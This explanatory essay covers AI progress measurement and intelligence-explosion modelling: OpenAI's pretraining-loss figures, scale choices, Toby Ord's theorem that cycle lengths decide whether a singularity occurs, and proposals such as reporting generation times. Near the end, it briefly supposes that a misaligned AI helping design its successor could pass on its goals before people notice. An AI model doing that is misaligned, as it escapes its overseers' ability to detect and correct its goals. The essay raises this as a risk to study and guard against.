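*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's measurements of pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not directly affect. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction and allows tighter compression, since dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help.

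OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) these models gave to the correct token was therefore 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The storage needed per token fell from 1.43 bits with GPT-3.5 to 1.10 with the later model.

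These changes look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore not be enough to predict a model's abilities.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier pace and less than eleven months at the later one.

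This steepening is unusual because standard scaling laws lead us to expect the opposite. In such a law,

L = E + KC^(−α),

where L is loss, C is the computing used in training, E is the lowest loss possible, and K and α are positive constants. If computing grows exponentially, the gap L − E shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the fall in loss becomes gentler over time. For the fall to steepen under this law, computing, or the efficiency with which developers use it, must for a while have grown faster than exponentially. A single large jump would be enough.

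### Two years of research at once

The LessWrong user gw (2026) objects in *gw's Shortform* that a one-off catch-up could explain the record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

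The earlier data support this account. GPT-4 came out in 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and o3, released two years later, had a loss of 0.902. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a burst of progress with a period that included two years of almost no improvement. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, which is less than half the recent pace and almost three times the earlier one. If research advanced steadily but its results reached the models late, the trend in loss would change sharply even though the pace of research had not changed.

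OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The loss record is therefore consistent with a feedback loop that has just begun, but most of the steepening that METR measured is not evidence of one.

Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which could happen in at least two ways. First, the models' training data may differ. OpenAI warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would do poorly on this test partly because of what they were trained on, so their scores are a poor guide to their general abilities. Similarly, a later model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without being better at everything else. Second, the tokens may have changed. Suppose a text takes 100 tokens and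 the model's loss is 0.9 per token, a total of 90. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 90 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.0. OpenAI did adopt a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, so without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could conceal some real progress.

Loss can't reach zero, because some details of a text are impossible to predict, and OpenAI doesn't know how low the floor E is. It expects that near the floor, small gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Whether progress is slowing or speeding up can therefore also depend on the value of E. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.75 closes about 1% of the remaining gap if the floor is zero, but 10% if it is 0.66.

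The floor also changes the size of the acceleration. The factor of seven applies only to the loss itself, whereas scaling laws suggest tracking the percentage by which the gap L − E shrinks each year. If the average loss is taken as 0.945 in the earlier period and 0.83 in the later one, METR's slopes imply that this percentage became roughly 8 times as large with a floor of zero, 9 times with a floor of 0.3 and 11 times with a floor of 0.6.

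### Measures that put models in a different order

Loss and benchmark results can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores there come from Anthropic's internal version of ECI.

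| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower capability score than o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

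A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. The mismatch reversed in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while ECI has not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing additional output tokens before they answer, a skill that loss doesn't capture.

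Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data on real work inside OpenAI and Google give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a curve that fits one kind may not fit the other. In a model of recursive self-improvement, the relevant horizon is the one for AI research as companies actually do it.

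### What a change of scale alters

Some measures disagree only because they use different scales. In chess, an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies those odds by about 1.78. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Ord argues that it is unclear which description is better, which weakens the complaint that chess programs have improved "only" linearly.

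A steady gain on ECI and an exponentially growing time horizon could describe the same progress. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes linear, exponential-plus growth becomes quadratic and double-exponential growth becomes exponential. Whether AI progress counts as superexponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale, and there is often no agreed reason to choose one over another.

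A singularity remains after switching to a log scale, as it did in Moravec's computers-only model. Let B = ln A and suppose dA/dt = f(A). When A rises by a small amount dA, B rises by dA/A at a speed of f(A)/A. Dividing B's rise by its speed gives dA/f(A), which is also the time A takes to rise by dA. Each part of the curve therefore takes the same time on both scales, so the total time to infinity is the same too.

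The argument requires B to become infinite whenever A does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity is similar to its logarithm but not to a percentage, which stops at 100.

### Infinite time between failures

Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by the failure rate.

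| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola with a singularity at month 10, although the success rate has risen in a straight line throughout. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a singularity at the black hole's edge, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole. Changing the coordinates removes it, so Ord calls it a coordinate singularity, but the singularity at the centre remains.

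The time horizon resembles a time between failures. If an AI had the same small chance h of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, it would complete a task of T minutes with probability e^(−hT), and its 50% horizon would be (ln 2)/h. Each halving of the error rate would double the horizon. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially and indefinitely, but if the rate fell in a straight line to zero, the horizon would become infinite when the rate reached zero. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR finds about a fifth.

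Loss could produce the same effect. If the loss L kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, and its floor were 0.6, it would reach the floor in about a year. Capability measured as 1/(L − 0.6) would then have a singularity, although the model would only be predicting the text as well as possible.

In the AI Futures Model, the horizon can become infinite while effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) is still finite. The two measures are therefore not similar in Ord's sense. Ord adds that an AI with an infinite horizon would complete the benchmark's kinds of tasks with perfect reliability, whatever their length, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Other systems could solve harder problems, or solve the same ones with much less compute.

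Effective compute also has limits as a measure. Even with infinite effective compute, present methods might fail in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's accelerating measures mostly leave out these subjects.

An infinite horizon would also do little by itself to sustain an intelligence explosion. The horizon is how long an AI can work without failing, and Ord doubts that lengthening it would rapidly shorten the time needed to build each successor.

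## Ord's model: how the length of each improvement cycle limits growth

Ord's own model, which Forethought published in August 2026, centers on the time needed to build each successive AI system. Most of the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so research speeds up as soon as AI gets slightly better. In practice, a better AI system speeds up research only after people or machines have designed, trained, tested and deployed it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term already used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

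Many feedback processes move in steps too short to notice. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps but seems to rise smoothly. Some steps in improving AI are long enough to change the mathematics of growth. Designing a better way to pretrain language models takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

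### Adding A² in every cycle

Let Aₙ be capability after n cycles. Suppose that every cycle takes the same time and adds A² to A:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ².

In the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A grows hyperbolically. If A starts at 1 and we measure time in cycles, it becomes infinite at the end of the first cycle. The table below shows the stepwise version with six-month cycles. The last column is six months divided by the number of doublings in the cycle.

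| Cycle | Month it ends | A | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 18 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.3 million | 0.55 |
| 6 | 36 | about 10^13 | 0.28 |

Once A is large, each cycle nearly squares it, so growth is double-exponential. The simulation of the hyperbola also grew this way when it took monthly steps, but those steps were a source of error. In Ord's model the steps are real improvement cycles, and the smooth hyperbola is an approximation of the growth they produce.

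Larger gains per cycle cannot produce a singularity unless the cycles also get shorter. If every cycle adds e^A to A, A goes from 1 to more than 10^19 in three cycles and soon outgrows any double exponential, but it is still finite after every cycle.

### The singularity theorem

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound. In symbols, the two conditions are

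ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞,

where Σ is the sum over all cycles.

The proof has three cases. If the cycle lengths have no finite total, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting value plus that total. If the cycle lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many cycles fit into the time ΣTₙ, and A passes every finite level before that time ends.

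Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years, so that the first four take twelve, six, four and three months. The total time grows without limit as cycles are added, and there is no singularity. It reaches ten years only after 12,367 cycles, by which time a cycle takes about 43 minutes. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/2^n years, the first three take six months, three months and six weeks, and infinitely many cycles take exactly one year in total. A singularity then occurs at the end of that year, even if the gains also shrink so that the nth cycle adds only 1/n.

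The dividing line is very fine, because cycle lengths of 1/n^1.01 already have a finite total. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1 with a first cycle of one year, A passes 10^600 in just over two years in the first process, while in the second it has grown by only about 69 after fifty years and becomes infinite after about 101 years. As with the continuous laws, whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to its near-term growth.

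### Doubling times that shrink while cycles don't

A doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain:

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁).

For example, a company that builds a system twice as capable every three months has the same doubling time as one that builds a system sixteen times as capable every year, but its generation time is three months rather than twelve.

In the A² example, the doubling time falls from six months to about eight days and keeps roughly halving, while every cycle still takes six months. A chart of doubling times shows that progress is accelerating, but not whether the cause is shorter cycles or bigger advances in each cycle, and only shorter cycles can lead to a singularity.

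In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit before a finite date. If improvement cycles had a minimum length, the pattern could not continue up to that date, because the last cycle before it would have to contain infinitely many doublings.

### A floor of one month

Suppose every cycle doubles capability, the first cycle takes six months, and each later cycle takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into 6/0.1 = 60 months, by the same formula as for AI 2027's shrinking doublings, so the singularity comes at month 60.

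With a minimum cycle length of one month, the process is the same until about month 50. By then capability has doubled 17 times, and the next cycle is due to last almost exactly a month. From that point, capability doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. A short loop counts the doublings up to month 60:

```
T = 6                    # length of the next cycle, in months
t = 0
doublings = 0
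while t + T <= 60:
    t = t + T
    doublings = doublings + 1
    T = max(0.9*T, 1)    # 10% shorter, but never under a month
```

The loop ends with 27 doublings. If the last line were `T = 0.9*T`, the loop would never end in exact arithmetic. The table compares both versions with one in which every cycle takes six months.

| Month | Doublings, six-month cycles | Doublings, shrinking cycles | Doublings, shrinking cycles with floor |
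|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 48 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 54 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 57 | 9 | 28 | 24 |
| 60 | 10 | infinite | 27 |
| 72 | 12 | none | 39 |

The two shrinking versions are identical until month 50, so data from the first four years could not reveal the one-month floor. But capability at month 60 depends heavily on where the floor lies. A one-month floor allows a 134-million-fold gain by then. A three-month floor would take effect around month 31 and allow only 16 doublings, a 65,536-fold gain.

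Ord argues that training time has a minimum and expects it to be reached, though he doesn't estimate how long it is. He accepts that AI systems might speed up the training of their successors, as Eth and Davidson had suggested, and that cycles would shrink fast enough for a singularity if this could go on forever. A minimum cycle length limits how often doublings can occur, whereas the falling returns that end the explosion in Forethought's simulation make each doubling harder to achieve.

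### From a slow exponential to a plateau

Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases, which he numbers from 0.

| Phase | What happens to the cycle | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers set its length | Slow exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and shortens it | Superexponential |
| 2 | It stays near its minimum length | Fast exponential |
| 3 | Each cycle brings less as A nears a ceiling | Levels off |

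In phase 1, the growth rate climbs from its human-only level to its machine-speed level. This rise must slow towards the end, so the superexponential curves would fit only the earlier part of the phase. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to that part could predict the next few doublings well and still be wrong to predict a singularity.

Phase 2 is exponential only if each cycle keeps multiplying capability by about the same factor. Ord considers this quite plausible but offers no data for it. If each cycle at the minimum length added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If the gains grew faster than A, for example if each cycle added A², growth would still be superexponential. A minimum cycle length rules out a singularity in all these cases, but does little to determine how fast capability grows.

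For phase 3, Ord borrows the equation for logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate far below it. When capability is a thousandth of K, the second term lowers the growth rate by only 0.1%, but at half of K it cuts the rate in half. Phase 2 can also be short. Suppose the ceiling in the worked example were a billion times the starting capability. Monthly doubling from month 50 would then reach it by month 63 if growth didn't slow along the way.

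### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists several points at which an explosion might stop before AI reasons perfectly, though writers on the subject sometimes assume it would continue until then.

| Ceiling | Reason progress would stop |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could not predict some chaotic systems |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
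| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
| Training data | Data leave out much knowledge that depends on context or that people can't put into words |
| Starting system | Flaws in the first AI may stall the process before any other limit applies |

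These ceilings could be many orders of magnitude apart. Two explosions that began with different chips, algorithms or data could therefore end at different levels, and neither would have to produce anything close to an all-knowing machine. Long before a system was the best of its kind, it might also become so large or complex that improving it further was impractical.

### Fast loops and slow loops

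Several improvement loops run at once in AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* combines three of them and says that software has the shortest delays and chip production, which requires new factories, has the longest. Within software, an AI can redesign its scaffold (the program that organises its work) in seconds, while a new round of pretraining takes months.

The theorem's reasoning still holds if there are finitely many loops and each has a minimum length. A one-minute loop and a three-month loop together produce at most 525,604 improvements in a year. But the shortest loop largely determines the limit, and a one-minute minimum hardly constrains growth. In the worked example, capability would follow the curve towards the singularity through about 118 doublings, until roughly ten minutes before month 60.

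How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on whether a fast loop can keep going by itself. Ord thinks it can't, because fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If a better scaffold can at most double a model's performance, it adds at most one doubling to whatever new models contribute, and the pace of new models determines growth in the long run. His view is reasonable for scaffolds but less certain for AI systems that fine-tune their own weights, another loop Ord lists, because fine-tuning changes the model itself without a full new round of pretraining.

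Overlap raises another difficulty. Thousands of AI researchers would not finish their work at the same moment. As their numbers grew, the gaps between improvements could shrink to nothing even if each improvement took three months to come into use. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a paper that builds partly on Ord's, show that this would not restore the singularity. They take the research equation that Forethought uses and add a fixed delay D before better AI joins the research effort:

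dA/dt = δC^λ A(t)^(1−β) A(t − D)^λ.

Ideas get harder to find as current capability, A(t), rises, but the amount of research labour depends on capability D months ago. During the first D months, all the labour comes from systems that existed before the start, so A remains finite. The same reasoning applies to each later interval of D months. If the returns to research, ρ = λ/β, are above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by ρ every D months. A therefore grows double-exponentially instead of becoming infinite in finite time, as it would without the delay.

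With a delay of three months and returns of 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. At Forethought's median returns of 1.2, it would double about every 11 months. In this model, whether there is a singularity depends on how long an improvement takes to start helping with research, not on the time between releases.

Li and colleagues thus support Ord on overlapping work, but they warn that their proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements feed back instantly. A loop with no delay and returns above 1 could produce a singularity by itself. No real loop is instantaneous, but the one-minute example shows that a very short one could follow nearly all of the same growth curve.

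### What a company's records could show

Ord warns that, as with the integral test, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because both conditions in the theorem concern the whole infinite series. Cycles of 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months could keep shrinking towards zero or stop shrinking at four months, and a slow period could come before a much faster one. Near the threshold for a singularity, tiny differences determine whether one occurs, and existing measures of AI capability are far too noisy to detect them. Ord therefore suggests also looking at whether the returns to research are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far cycles can shorten.

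He proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the worked example, such reports would give early warning that cycles are shrinking. The second cycle is already 10% shorter than the first, but for the first two years the number of finished systems is the same as with fixed six-month cycles.

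Companies would need a common definition of generation time, however. Suppose a company takes a year to build each system and starts a new one every six months. A finished system can help with all the work on the next one to start, and with the second half of the work on the one already under way. The generation time could be anything from six months to a year, depending on which half of the work matters more. Ord acknowledges that some loops have no clear generations.

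Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also identifies the length of the development cycle as something to measure. In that model, a number R compares how much a gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder that research becomes. If R is above 1, a small gain grows from cycle to cycle. More staff and computing power make it grow faster, but its growth rate can never exceed ln R divided by the length of the cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, for example, the gain takes at least ten months to double. Halving the cycle halves this minimum. Burtsev adds that a large enough research effort can produce fast progress even when R is below 1, so fast progress is not a reliable sign that R is above 1.

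Detecting any kind of acceleration may take too long to be useful. Li and colleagues study a version of the research loop with no delay, in which improvements arrive at random but more often as capability rises. They imagine an observer who records every improvement and knows both the starting pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. They ask how many improvements the observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

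| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average wait (months) | Average time left before the singularity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |

The settings are illustrative, so the months are not a forecast, but they suggest that progress in large, infrequent steps gives much less warning than progress in small ones. Real observers know far less than the ideal observer. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements guarantees that they will detect it. Even the ideal observer learns only that growth is accelerating. In the model, a singularity always follows, but the observer would still have to find out whether real cycles have a minimum length.

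### Ten years of progress in one

Progress can be dangerously fast without a singularity or any change in the type of curve. If human researchers alone would have produced the trajectory A(t), a constant tenfold speed-up produces A(10t). A capability that doubled every six months would still grow exponentially, but it would double every 18 days. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, which Ord considers enough to create many of the dangers of an explosion.

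Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, according to a summary of his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He still sees several dangers in a temporary speed-up. AI might accelerate work on capabilities more than work on safety and regulation, leaving society less prepared for each new level of capability. If five years of advances came in one year, there might be no time for the smaller failures that usually prompt new rules. A company that began a tenfold speed-up a year before its rival would gain ten years of progress in that year. A misaligned AI that helped design its successor could pass on its goals, and shorter cycles would leave less time to notice them before the next system inherited them.

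In the same interview, Ord mentions a speed limit on annual capability gains as one form a moratorium could take. In his model, a limit on percentage growth would turn superexponential growth into exponential growth, just as a minimum cycle length would. Regulators wouldn't need to know whether progress had been heading for a singularity, but they would need an agreed measure of capability, because the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another.
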